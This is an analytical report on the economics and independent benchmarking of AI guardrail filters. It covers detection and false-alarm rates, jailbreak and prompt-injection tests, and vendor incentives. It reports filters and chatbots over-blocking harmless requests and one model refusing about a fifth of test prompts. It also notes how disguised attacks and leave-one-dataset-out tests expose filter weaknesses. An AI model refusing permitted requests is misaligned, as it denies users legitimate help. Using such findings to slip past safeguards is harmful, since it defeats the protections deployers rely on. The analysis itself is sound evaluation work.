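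Good vendors can also prove their quality. Suppose three filters miss 5%, 15% and 30% of harmful messages, and buyers know only the average, about 17%. The best vendor gains by publishing a credible test result. Once it does, buyers expect the other two to miss 22.5% on average, so the second-best vendor also gains by publishing. Buyers can then infer that the remaining vendor is the worst. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes the economist David Autor, who calls this the "full disclosure principle" and says it depends on having a credible way to disclose and on the cost of disclosure. An advertisement claiming "up to 99% efficacy" is not credible disclosure, because any of the three vendors could print it.

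### What buyers can and cannot observe

Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics are well known, clothes as search goods, which people inspect before buying, and wine as an experience good, which people judge after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers often cannot verify even after they have used and paid for the service (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). After a car repair, for example, the driver knows that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part.

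A filter combines several of these types of goods. Buyers can see its price in advance and notice its delays and false alarms within days of use. But misses leave no trace, so for most buyers the detection rate is a credence quality. Competition should therefore work quite well on price, speed and false alarms, but much less well on detection. A vendor could win customers by raising its thresholds, because buyers would notice the drop in false alarms but not the extra misses.

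The credence problem exists partly because checking quality costs money. A deployer can collect a few hundred harmful messages, have people label them and run them through five products. Large companies can afford this, and small ones can use published comparisons. A driver who wants to check a car repair has to hire a second mechanic each time, but one test of a filter can inform thousands of buyers, at least until the vendor changes the product or attackers change their methods.

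*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market in which customers cannot assess the service they need before or after they buy it, and proves that no equilibrium is free of fraud. The result concerns experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the solution, so it doesn't carry over directly to filters, but it shows that adding competitors need not make sellers honest. By contrast, *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* (2021) summarises earlier theory in which even a monopolist serves customers efficiently and without fraud if it is liable for insufficient treatment. Who is liable for a bad result may therefore matter more than the number of sellers.

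### How bad filters can drive out good ones

Akerlof's main example is the market for used cars, where owners know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality below 1 will sell. The average car for sale then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars are sold.

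Suppose buyers would pay up to $150,000 for a good filter and $15,000 for a bad one, and half the products are good. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $82,500. A vendor of a good filter needs $100,000, so it either leaves the market or stops spending on detection. Buyers then expect a bad filter and pay at most $15,000.

This market doesn't collapse as Akerlof's used-car market does, because a contract or a regulator may still require buyers to have some filter. Vendors will probably sell many filters, but of poor quality.

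Akerlof's buyers would have paid for quality if they could have recognised it, so credible test results would bring the good vendor back to them. The travel company in the first example knew exactly how good both filters were and chose the cheap one anyway. A company that faces no penalty for misses could use the same test results to find the cheapest product that still counts as a filter. Akerlof's customers also punish a bad brand because they suffer from its faults, but the people harmed by a bad filter are the defrauded hotel guests, who are not the vendor's customers.

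*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a market where switching is also hard. A vendor sells an AI system and chooses how much evidence to provide about it and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer buys only if the evidence meets a fixed minimum, such as a set of documents, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. When harm occurs, the regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is usable evidence.

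In this model, the vendor produces only the minimum evidence required, because more would cost money and make penalties more likely. It spends more on reducing harm when it is more likely to be caught, and the customer's monitoring raises that chance. But a customer that can't easily leave has less to gain from finding faults, so it monitors less. The vendor then spends less on prevention, while its documents look the same.

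In a numerical example by Burnat and Davidson, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, 37% with high switching costs, and 27% with low ones. Adding strong independent audit rights to low switching costs reduces it to zero, although under their formula such audits would do so at any switching cost. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, so only the direction of the effects is informative.

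The model also has only one vendor, so it can't show how much competition would help. It assumes that penalties fall on the vendor, whereas guardrail laws mostly place the duty on the deployer, so it fits the guardrail market best where a customer can pass its penalties back to the vendor by contract. It still reveals a weakness in the case for competition, which is that switching vendors can be difficult. Replacing a filter may take only a few lines of code, but the deployer also has to set new thresholds and rebuild its logs and reports. A filter bundled with a firewall is even harder to drop.

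### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

The first example might suggest that authorities should simply raise the fine for a miss until every company buys the good filter. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, shows how this can go wrong in banking. The model has five steps:

1. A transaction is either money laundering or legitimate.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a high or low signal of suspicion, which is sometimes wrong.
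3. The bank decides whether to report the transaction. Each report costs it money, and a report cannot convey exactly how suspicious the bank is.
4. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering and the bank had not reported it, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

To see how the fine matters, suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then about 8.3% after a high signal and about 0.11% after a low one. Monitoring costs $10 per transaction, a report costs $50, and the government uncovers the truth about 1% of the transactions the bank does not report.

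If the bank monitors and reports only high signals, it spends an average of $15.40 per transaction, because 10.8% of transactions give a high signal. In return, it avoids a fine on the 0.009% of transactions that are laundering, give a high signal and would otherwise have come to light. This is worthwhile if the fine exceeds about $171,000. If the fine is much smaller, the bank doesn't monitor at all.

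But the bank still risks a fine on low-signal transactions, because about 0.11% of them are laundering and the government would uncover 1% of those. When the fine exceeds about $4.5 million, the expected fine on a low-signal transaction is more than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank reports every transaction. A reported transaction is then no more likely to be laundering than one picked at random (1%), so the reports are useless to investigators.

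Takáts calls this crying wolf. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts compares this pattern to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise. Very high fines leave society worse off than no fines, because the bank still has to monitor and report but there are no more prosecutions than before.

Less intuitively, the model also implies that the right fine is lower when laundering does more harm. This is because the government then investigates more, so an unreported crime is more likely to be discovered and a smaller fine has the same effect on the bank. Takáts suggests lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the example above, an extra $50 per report would double the fine at which the bank starts to report everything.

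The basic model treats the accuracy of the bank's signal as fixed, so it is better at explaining how a bank uses a tool than which tool it buys. But a more accurate signal widens the range of fines that work, so better tools would make it safer to penalise misses.

The evidence for crying wolf is mixed. Takáts points out that American banks' reports kept rising after 1999 while money-laundering prosecutions declined. That fits his model, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares Italian banks' reporting before and after inspections with that of other banks. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which has a middle range in which pressure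 improves reporting, and it suggests that ordinary supervisory pressure can stay within that range.

### What the model predicts for filters

A deployer that is fined for misses but not for wrongful blocks faces a similar choice with each message. It has reason to block if the chance that the message is harmful, multiplied by the expected penalty, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, multiplied by the business lost through a wrongful block. Suppose a wrongful block loses the company $2. At an expected penalty of $36, it would block any message with more than about a 5.3% chance of being harmful. If the fine rises to $100,000 and the authorities still discover 1% of misses, the expected penalty is $1,000 and the cutoff falls to about 0.2%. The travel company's chatbot would then refuse some messages that are more than 99% likely to be harmless, and it might refuse to discuss card payments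 at all.

The $2 covers only the company's loss. A user who needed the answer may lose far more, and nobody fines the company for that. A penalty on misses alone can therefore move a deployer from too little filtering to too much. China's test rules also cap wrongful refusals, in a rough attempt to deal with both errors.

Still, chatbots that block paying customers have some protection against crying wolf, because the deployer loses some business with each false alarm, and that loss works like Takáts's reporting fee. The danger is greater where a false alarm loses the deployer almost nothing. Under the California and New York companion laws, an operator loses little by showing a crisis hotline number to anyone who mentions death. Takáts describes a similar problem with product warnings. Manufacturers risk lawsuits if they leave a warning out and lose nothing by adding one, so customers face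 long lists of warnings and stop reading them. Users could stop reading hotline notices too.

Flagging messages for review instead of blocking them is an intermediate case. The deployer pays for any review, but it can also leave the flags unread and still show an auditor the log.

### Symbolic compliance

Unlike the careful calculation described so far, the process that the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied doesn't require anyone to calculate or act in bad faith. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024) summarises Edelman's research on how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers created new offices, posts and grievance procedures. When such a response survived a legal challenge, other employers tended to copy it. In a 1999 article, Edelman and two co-authors described how employers came to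 see grievance procedures as protection from liability, however little the procedures reduced discrimination. Courts sometimes treated the existence of a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort.

*When organizations rule* (2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred more over time to employers' compliance structures. Deference was most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when judges had to rule on organisational attributes they could not observe. An AI filter's detection rate is that kind of attribute. In a related analysis, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* found that employers did much better in cases where judges relied on such structures uncritically. Some of those employers may have had stronger cases, so this result does not prove that deference decided the outcome.

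*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) applies the idea to AI, defining symbolic compliance as adopting governance structures, documentation or reviews that satisfy regulators "without materially altering underlying practices or risk outcomes". Buying a filter just to check a box is one form of this. Companies already sell ready-made compliance with privacy law. Waldman's *Outsourcing Privacy* cites a trade association's list of more than 250 companies that sell privacy technology, much of it marketed as help with legal compliance.

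The calculating buyer in the first example picks the cheapest product that satisfies the rule. If companies instead copy whatever has become accepted, as in Edelman's account, they may pay a great deal for a well-known filter that detects no more than a free one. High prices and a large market share would then be no evidence of quality.

According to Talking About Organizations, Edelman named three features of a law that lead companies to work out its meaning for themselves, which are ambiguity, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. This implies that symbolic compliance should not appear where a law states a clear result, somebody measures that result, and failure reliably costs more than prevention. That is an inference, since Edelman mostly studied laws with the opposite features. A clear numerical target may also create a problem, because companies can tune their products to the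 official test.

### Observations that would refute these arguments

The arithmetic above holds whatever companies do, but the conclusions about guardrails also depend on factual assumptions, each of which evidence could disprove.

| Premise | Argument that needs it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot compare detection rates | Credence goods; lemons | Buyers routinely run their own tests, and filters that detect more gain customers or command higher prices |
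| Better detection costs noticeably more | Filter choice; lemons | Independent tests find that cheap or free filters detect as much as expensive ones, at similar false-positive rates |
| A miss costs the buyer little | Filter choice | Courts, regulators or customers regularly make deployers pay more per miss than the break-even amount |
| Buyers cannot easily switch vendors | Lock-in | Customers leave a vendor soon after it does badly in a public test |
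| Wrongful blocks cost the deployer little | Crying wolf | Deployers that face heavier penalties for misses keep their false-positive rates steady |
| Authorities accept the presence of a tool as proof | Symbolic compliance | Supervisors or courts regularly act against firms that have a filter but cannot show that it works |

The case for competition would be weaker if vendors' detection rates did not improve as they gained customers, or if buyers switched vendors mostly over price and false alarms. Relying on independent judges of quality would work less well if those judges were lenient toward the vendors who pay them, which experiments on paid auditors can test. Proposals for regulatory markets, in which companies would choose among licensed private regulators, face the same risk.

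Anyone can check some of these premises by running two filters on the same messages and comparing their prices. The cost of a miss is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many misses the authorities discover, and nobody knows the total. Comparing laws may help. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images requires working safeguards and carries large fines, while New York's law on companion chatbots requires only "reasonable efforts". If Edelman's conditions matter, image services in Europe should spend more on testing their filters than companion-chatbot operators of similar size in New York. If they spend about the same, something other than the wording of the law and the size of the penalty is driving what companies buy.

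## Independent tests of guardrail products

Several research groups have run competing filters on the same messages, and the results differ sharply by task. The best free filters catch about 93% to 95% of plainly harmful requests with almost no false alarms, while some well-known commercial services miss a quarter to a half of these requests. When requests were disguised, every specialised detector in the largest test wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

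### How BELLS-O compares filters

That test is BELLS-O, the comparison of 33 systems by Waibl and colleagues. They work at Graz University of Technology, in the research programme SPAR, and at CeSIA, an AI-safety centre in Paris, none of which is a guardrail vendor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work with a grant.

The team measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost, and reported the four separately because the right balance depends on the deployer. Its main test of input filters has 100 prompts in each of eleven categories of harm, plus 300 harmless ones. In a typical category, the team wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from public datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two authors approved every prompt and left out borderline cases. A second test, for output filters, has 1,300 pairs of requests and replies. The remaining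 tests cover jailbreaks, with about 19,000 prompts from four datasets, and prompt injection, with about 2,200 from two.

Machine-written test prompts can favour some products. In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system, but another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After the team reworded those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

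### Results on plainly harmful requests

The table shows eight of the 24 systems that Waibl and colleagues tested on harmful requests. The last two columns cover categories that matter for earlier examples. The travel company needs a filter that recognises scams, and companion chatbots in California and New York need one that recognises suicidal users.

| System | Supplier and terms | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Scams and manipulation detected | Self-harm detected |
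|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Qwen, free to download | 94.9% | 0.0% | 93% | 91% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | IBM, free to download | 93.1% | 0.3% | 94% | 81% |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | Check Point, commercial | 89.6% | 20.3% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | OpenAI, paid | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 67% |
| omni-moderation | OpenAI, free service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 38% | 87% |
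| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, free to download | 70.4% | 2.0% | 50% | 64% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft, paid | 52.9% | 1.7% | 26% | 90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google, free to download | 18.3% | 0.0% | 2% | 36% |

The five best systems at screening output detected between 94.3% and 96.1% of harmful replies, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. Lakera Guard detected 93.9% but wrongly flagged 14.0% of harmless replies. OpenAI's free service detected 69.9% of harmful replies.

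The category columns would change a buyer's choice. Azure AI Content Safety has the second-lowest overall score in the table, yet it caught 90% of the self-harm prompts, about as many as the leader. It also did well on hate speech and sexual content but caught only 7% of the prompts about cyber attacks, so it seems to suit a narrower set of harms than the test covers. It might be a reasonable choice for a companion chatbot, but it would be a poor one for the travel company because it missed about three in four of the prompts about scams and manipulation. Each category figure comes from about 100 prompts and could be off by nine points either way. A quota also limited the Azure test to one run, while most systems had five.

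The results suggest that, for plainly harmful content, better detection does not cost noticeably more, contrary to one assumption behind the economic argument about cheap and good filters. The filter that led the ranking is free to download, and running it on rented hardware cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts when the team sent them one at a time, and less than half a cent in large batches. Checking a million messages would cost around $130 at most, although a real deployer would also pay for engineers and for hardware that is idle overnight. A company that uses a much weaker filter may not be saving money on detection. It may never have compared products, or it may be paying for a familiar name, technical support or a bundle that includes the filter.

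The scores fit fairly well with the earlier prediction that competition would work better on false alarms than on detection. In the tests on harmful requests, 19 of the 24 systems wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts, while detection rates ranged from 18% to 95%. This support is weak because many of the systems are free models whose developers do not depend on paying customers. Lakera Guard also produced the most false alarms, although as a commercial product it should have faced the most competitive pressure to avoid them.

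### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and over-blocking

For the jailbreak test, Waibl and colleagues reworded harmful requests in the unusual ways attackers do. They did the same to harmless requests, to see whether a detector reacts to a message's purpose or only to its odd form.

Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts, more than any other system, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. If half of a group of oddly worded prompts were harmful, about 54% of Lakera Guard's flags would be correct, barely better than the 50% expected from flagging at random. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, caught fewer harmful prompts (90.5%) but wrongly flagged only 15.9% of the harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags would be correct in the same group.

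Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, but detection rates alone can mislead buyers because a filter that flagged every message would score 100%. All five specialised jailbreak detectors wrongly flagged harmless messages, to varying degrees. Their median false-positive rate was 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the general models.

The 81.9% figure is an average over three datasets, and in one of them all 836 harmless prompts are variations on a single sentence. Without that dataset, the average would still be about 75%. A vendor could also object to the labels. Waibl and colleagues label a request harmless if what it asks for is harmless, even when it is worded like a jailbreak. A bank might be happy to block anyone who writes to its chatbot that way, but a company that sells a tool for writing fiction would not be, because many of its customers write in role-play.

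That objection doesn't explain the result on ordinary content, where Lakera Guard flagged about 61 of 300 everyday requests that two people had approved as clearly harmless. If 1,000 of a million messages were harmful, those rates would produce 896 correct flags and 202,797 false ones, a precision of about 0.4%. At the limits Check Point advertised for the product, precision would be 16.4%. The team tested the default policy, so a customer who changed the settings might get fewer false alarms but would probably miss more harmful messages.

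Specialised products did much better against prompt injection. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless texts, while PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged only 0.3%. PIGuard looks like a much better choice because it wrongly flagged far fewer texts and the difference in detection rates was not statistically significant. The best general model caught 69.2% of attacks.

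However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models. The team asked them whether a text was harmful, but an injected instruction, such as an order to ignore the previous question, can be harmless in itself. Most of the specialised detectors' lead also comes from one of the two datasets, and on the other, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% of the attacks.

### Settings, updates and the limits of the test

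A filter's score also depends on how the customer sets it up. Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. It detected 94.9% of harmful requests in the strict setting, which treats controversial messages as harmful, and 82.3% in the loose setting. A vendor could truthfully advertise the strict-setting figure to a customer who will use the loose setting.

Judges are just as sensitive to their instructions. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a short instruction with a longer one about content policy, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 86.1%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. They used the short instruction for every general model in the main comparison, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 can filter more accurately than the published scores suggest.

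Products can also change after they are tested. Compared with a run about six months earlier, Lakera Guard's detection rate on output had risen by 7.8 points, and its false-positive rate on input had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%. The team thinks a vendor update is the most likely cause. GPT-5.2's detection rate on input fell by 4.3 points. The team had requested the same dated version of the model both times and could not identify the cause. On input, 17 of the 22 systems stayed within two points of their earlier score. Still, a customer who buys a filter because of its test results may be running a different product by the time the contract is due for renewal.

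Some systems do not always give a usable answer. A small open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b, returned no verdict on about a fifth of the content prompts, mostly because it refused to process them. The published rates exclude those prompts, but a deployer has to decide whether to block or allow a prompt when the check returns no verdict.

BELLS-O's largest gap is that it contains no traffic from real deployments, so it cannot show what share of a company's harmful messages a filter would catch or how often the filter would interrupt ordinary customers. The prompts are short, direct and almost all in English. The test does not cover AI agents or attacks spread over several messages. Its harmless prompts are clearly harmless, so the false-positive rates leave out the cases that trouble moderators most, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses. The team expects borderline prompts to raise those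 rates but did not measure the effect.

### Hate speech and five commercial services

An older audit used many more messages but looked only at hate speech. Researchers at TU Berlin, the Hertie School and other German institutions sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Moderation*). Website operators use such services to screen what people post, and OpenAI's also served as ChatGPT's hate-speech filter.

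The team used four public datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with open abuse. SBIC concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen is partly machine-written and concentrates on coded hate that avoids slurs. In each cell below, the first number is the share of harmless texts that the service wrongly flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

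| Service | Civil Comments | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Jigsaw Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |

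Every service missed far more coded hate than open abuse. Perspective missed about a fifth of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and three quarters of those in ToxiGen. Google's service missed the least open abuse, but only because it flagged so much text, including more than half of the harmless texts. On the fourth dataset, HateXplain, which contains short posts with explicit language, all five services flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts.

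The table's 33.2% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen looks doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 70.3% for OpenAI on ToxiGen, which would imply a miss rate of about 54% on a balanced dataset. OpenAI's apparent lead on coded hate may therefore result from a mistake in the published numbers.

The team investigated why the services failed by swapping the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences and measuring which words raised scores. Words such as "gay", "Jews" and "Muslim" often raised the score by themselves. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services were more likely to miss hateful sentences that named no group or used an unfamiliar nickname for one.

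Two of the researchers then read a sample of about 2,000 errors. Counter-speech, in which someone answers or criticises hate and often quotes it, accounted for 6% to 9% of the false flags, depending on the service. Neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group made up another 6% to 27%. These are shares of the errors, so a website operator can't infer from them what proportion of all counter-speech a service would block. The two researchers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels, judging that 2% to 13% of the supposed false flags were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, but correcting the labels would not close gaps this large.

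The thresholds caused some of the poor results. Several services ranked texts by hatefulness much better than their yes-or-no decisions suggested, so a customer could have improved the results by changing the threshold. Choosing a better threshold requires labelled examples or advice from the vendor, and of the five suppliers only Jigsaw gave much advice. Google told customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy," even though a company might buy the service to show that it moderates hate speech.

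The tests ran between March and August 2024, so they describe products that are more than two years old. BELLS-O includes newer services from two of the same companies. On its 100 hate-speech prompts, OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 76% and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety 90%. Microsoft appears to have improved, but those prompts are unambiguous by design, so the scores do not show whether either company can now reliably detect coded hate.

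### How an honest figure can fail for the customer

Jigsaw's published figures for Perspective were true but misleading. The company reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 to 0.99. AUC is the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Because AUC compares scores, it does not depend on the customer's threshold.

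Hartmann and colleagues measured a score of 0.97 for Perspective on Civil Comments, a dataset published by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw. That matches Jigsaw's claim, but on the three datasets from other sources, Perspective scored between 0.70 and 0.83.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) systematically studied this kind of drop in filters that detect jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful requests. He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. He then tested this kind of classifier in two ways.

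Researchers ordinarily test a classifier for harmful prompts by shuffling prompts from all the datasets together, training on four fifths of them and testing on the rest, and repeating until every prompt has been in the test once. A classifier built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored an AUC of 0.996 this way, which means it ranked a harmless prompt as more harmful than a harmful one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs. A stricter test leaves one whole dataset out of training and tests the classifier on that dataset. The AUC then fell to 0.912, or about 88 wrongly ranked pairs in 1,000. Across classifiers built on four different models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

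The difference arises because each dataset has its own style. Suppose a vendor takes its harmless examples from company emails and its attacks from a collection of role-plays, then trains a filter on a random portion of them and tests it on the rest. The vendor can truthfully say that it tested the filter on unseen messages, but the filter can get nearly all of them right by learning that emails are harmless and role-plays are not. The same filter would do badly for a customer whose harmless users write role-plays and whose attackers write emails.

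Something similar happened when Fomin's classifier screened a set of real, harmless emails from the energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. On a set made up entirely of attacks, the share it missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%.

Fomin also showed that a classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the prompts do contain clues to their source. He does not claim to have proved that these clues cause the whole drop. Removing the 14 most suspicious features he found barely changed the result, and seven standard methods for helping classifiers generalize did not close the gap.

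He trained these classifiers himself, so the exact size of the drop does not carry over to products on sale. A customer's traffic may also resemble a vendor's test data more closely than one public dataset resembles another. But the BELLS-O results hint at the same problem. All 24 systems did better on harmful prompts from public datasets than on those the team wrote itself, though for one the difference was negligible. Llama Guard 4 caught 80.6% of the public prompts and 52.0% of the new ones. PolyGuard-Qwen, a free filter among the best in the ranking, caught 98.6% and 84.8%. The team may have written harder prompts, and the mix of categories was slightly different. Another likely reason is that developers train their filters on public datasets or similar data.

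All of these rates come from fixed sets of messages, and determined adversaries who adapt to a particular filter would lower them.

### Real conversations and a model's reasoning

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 filters that anyone can download, using prompts in English and Chinese. The researchers work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and at the oil company Aramco. Their harmful prompts come from an existing collection of attacks, but the harmless ones come from real users' conversations with a chatbot, which partly makes up for the lack of real traffic in BELLS-O.

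False alarms were much more common on this material. The most balanced filter for prompts, the larger PolyGuard model, wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe prompts and missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones. In BELLS-O, two PolyGuard models wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the harmless requests. Some of the difference may come from labelling, since Wu and colleagues used the votes of three language models to decide what was safe and had people review only the unclear cases. Even so, the difference suggests that false-positive rates measured on clearly harmless prompts understate false alarms in live use.

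The test focused on reasoning traces, the working notes that many models write before they answer. A model may set out a dangerous method in its notes and then refuse in its answer, which matters if the deployer displays or stores the notes. Wu and colleagues scored filters by F1, which combines precision and the detection rate. The filters averaged 76% on prompts, 71% on final answers and 66% on reasoning traces. The best filter scored 84% on the traces, but missed 13.7% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 4, although newer, scored below the larger Llama Guard 3 model at all three stages.

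Vendors' comparisons also often use F1, which, like precision, depends heavily on the share of test messages that are harmful. A filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 97% when half the messages are harmful, but 16% when one in 1,000 is.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether filters that explain their decisions point to the right passage, and found that they mostly don't. Even the best filter's explanations scored below 15% for overlap with the passages that annotators had marked. Companies that keep such explanations as audit evidence may therefore be recording reasons for blocking a message that have little to do with what was wrong with it.

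### Benchmarks that vendors run themselves

In 2025, Guardrails AI, a vendor that Harvey has since bought, published the AI Guardrails Index, which compares 24 systems in six categories, including jailbreaks, leaks of personal data and mentions of a customer's competitors. Waibl and colleagues credit it as one of the few earlier comparisons to report delay alongside F1. They also point out that Guardrails AI's own products are at the top of most categories.

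Those products may be the best at those tasks, but an honest vendor can also come first in its own test for other reasons. It tends to test the problems its product was built to solve, it knows the best settings for its own filter, and its test messages may resemble its training data. A vendor whose product does poorly can also decide not to publish the results.

Company figures can be compared with independent ones for two products. Check Point advertised detection above 98% and false positives below 0.5% for Lakera. In independent tests, detection ranged from 89.6% to 95.6% and false positives from 14.0% to 81.9%, depending on the task, though Check Point may have used different messages and settings. Independent testing confirmed Jigsaw's AUC for Perspective on the company's own dataset, but the AUC was at least 14 points lower on the others. The vendor's figures were more favorable in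 both cases, but two products are too few to estimate how much vendors exaggerate in general.

Working for a vendor doesn't by itself make a result unreliable. Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor, and his main finding is that high test scores, including his own, are inflated. His comparison with other companies' filters deserves more caution. At his stricter threshold, his classifier caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, against 48.5% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and 28.9% for Llama Guard. However, Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts and his classifier 3.7%, so the two were not equally strict. He also reports a result that doesn't favour his own method, which caught 64.7% of plainly harmful requests while Llama Guard caught 97.4%.

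In the same study, two free detectors built to catch prompt injection failed in opposite ways. Protect AI's detector wrongly flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but it caught just 8% of injections hidden in documents and other outside material. The detector from the German company deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Either company could make its detector look good by reporting only the favorable figure.

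Independent testers, by contrast, struggle to get access to the products. Hartmann and colleagues had to pay for some queries, and rate limits as low as one query per second made parts of their audit take weeks. Waibl and colleagues could not get access to two commercial guardrails, and some others offered only free trials too small for a single run of the test. As a result, the public evidence is best for free filters and the large technology companies' services, and thin for products from the specialist vendors that large security firms have been buying. Of the eight acquired vendors on Forrester's list, only Lakera and Protect AI have a product in BELLS-O, and Protect AI's entry is a tool anyone can download.

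## What supervisors found in the screening tools banks had bought

Financial supervisors have better access than independent testers of guardrails, because they can expect the firms they oversee to take part in tests. The UK's supervisor found that sanctions-screening systems generally recognised names spelled exactly as on the official list but did worse on slightly altered ones. Several firms needed their vendor to explain why a name had raised no alert. In the EU, national authorities linked compliance technology to serious weaknesses at more than half of the institutions they reported to a central database in 2023 and 2024. Many of the faults came from how firms set up, checked and paid for their tools, so a better product would not have prevented them.

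### Direct tests of sanctions screening in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, payment companies, insurers and other financial firms in the UK. It has assessed the sanctions controls of more than 150 firms since February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and the UK began adding many more people and companies to its sanctions list. The latest findings are in the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026). As part of this work, the FCA tests firms' systems directly with a tool it built, which uses test data to measure how well a system identifies the people and organisations on the list.

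When a test name matched the list exactly, 90% of the systems' alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party. That share fell to 75% when the name had a small change, such as a minor spelling variation.

As worded, those figures measure how many alerts were correct, not how many sanctioned names the systems found. If a tester enters 100 sanctioned names and the system raises 60 alerts, 54 of them for the right person, then 90% of its alerts are correct, but it has identified only 54 of the 100 people. The FCA may have meant something closer to a detection rate, since it presents the first figure as evidence that firms were generally effective at finding exact matches. In that case, systems missed about one exact name in ten and one altered name in four. The FCA also gives no breakdown by firm or vendor, so a bank can't use the results to choose a screening tool, and nobody outside the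 FCA can tell whether most systems did slightly badly or a few did very badly.

Failing on an exact name sounds odd for software whose job is to compare text. But a screening system typically doesn't compare a listed name as it stands. It imports the list, splits each entry into fields, deals with titles, and scores how similar the result is to a customer's name. The FCA found faults at several of these steps:

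- Some systems removed titles inconsistently or merged them into the name itself. Titles and other honorifics could then pull the score for a true match below the alert threshold.
- Some excluded one-word names, or names containing digits, by default.
- Some could not handle very long names, which exceeded a character limit and either failed without raising an alert or needed manual work.

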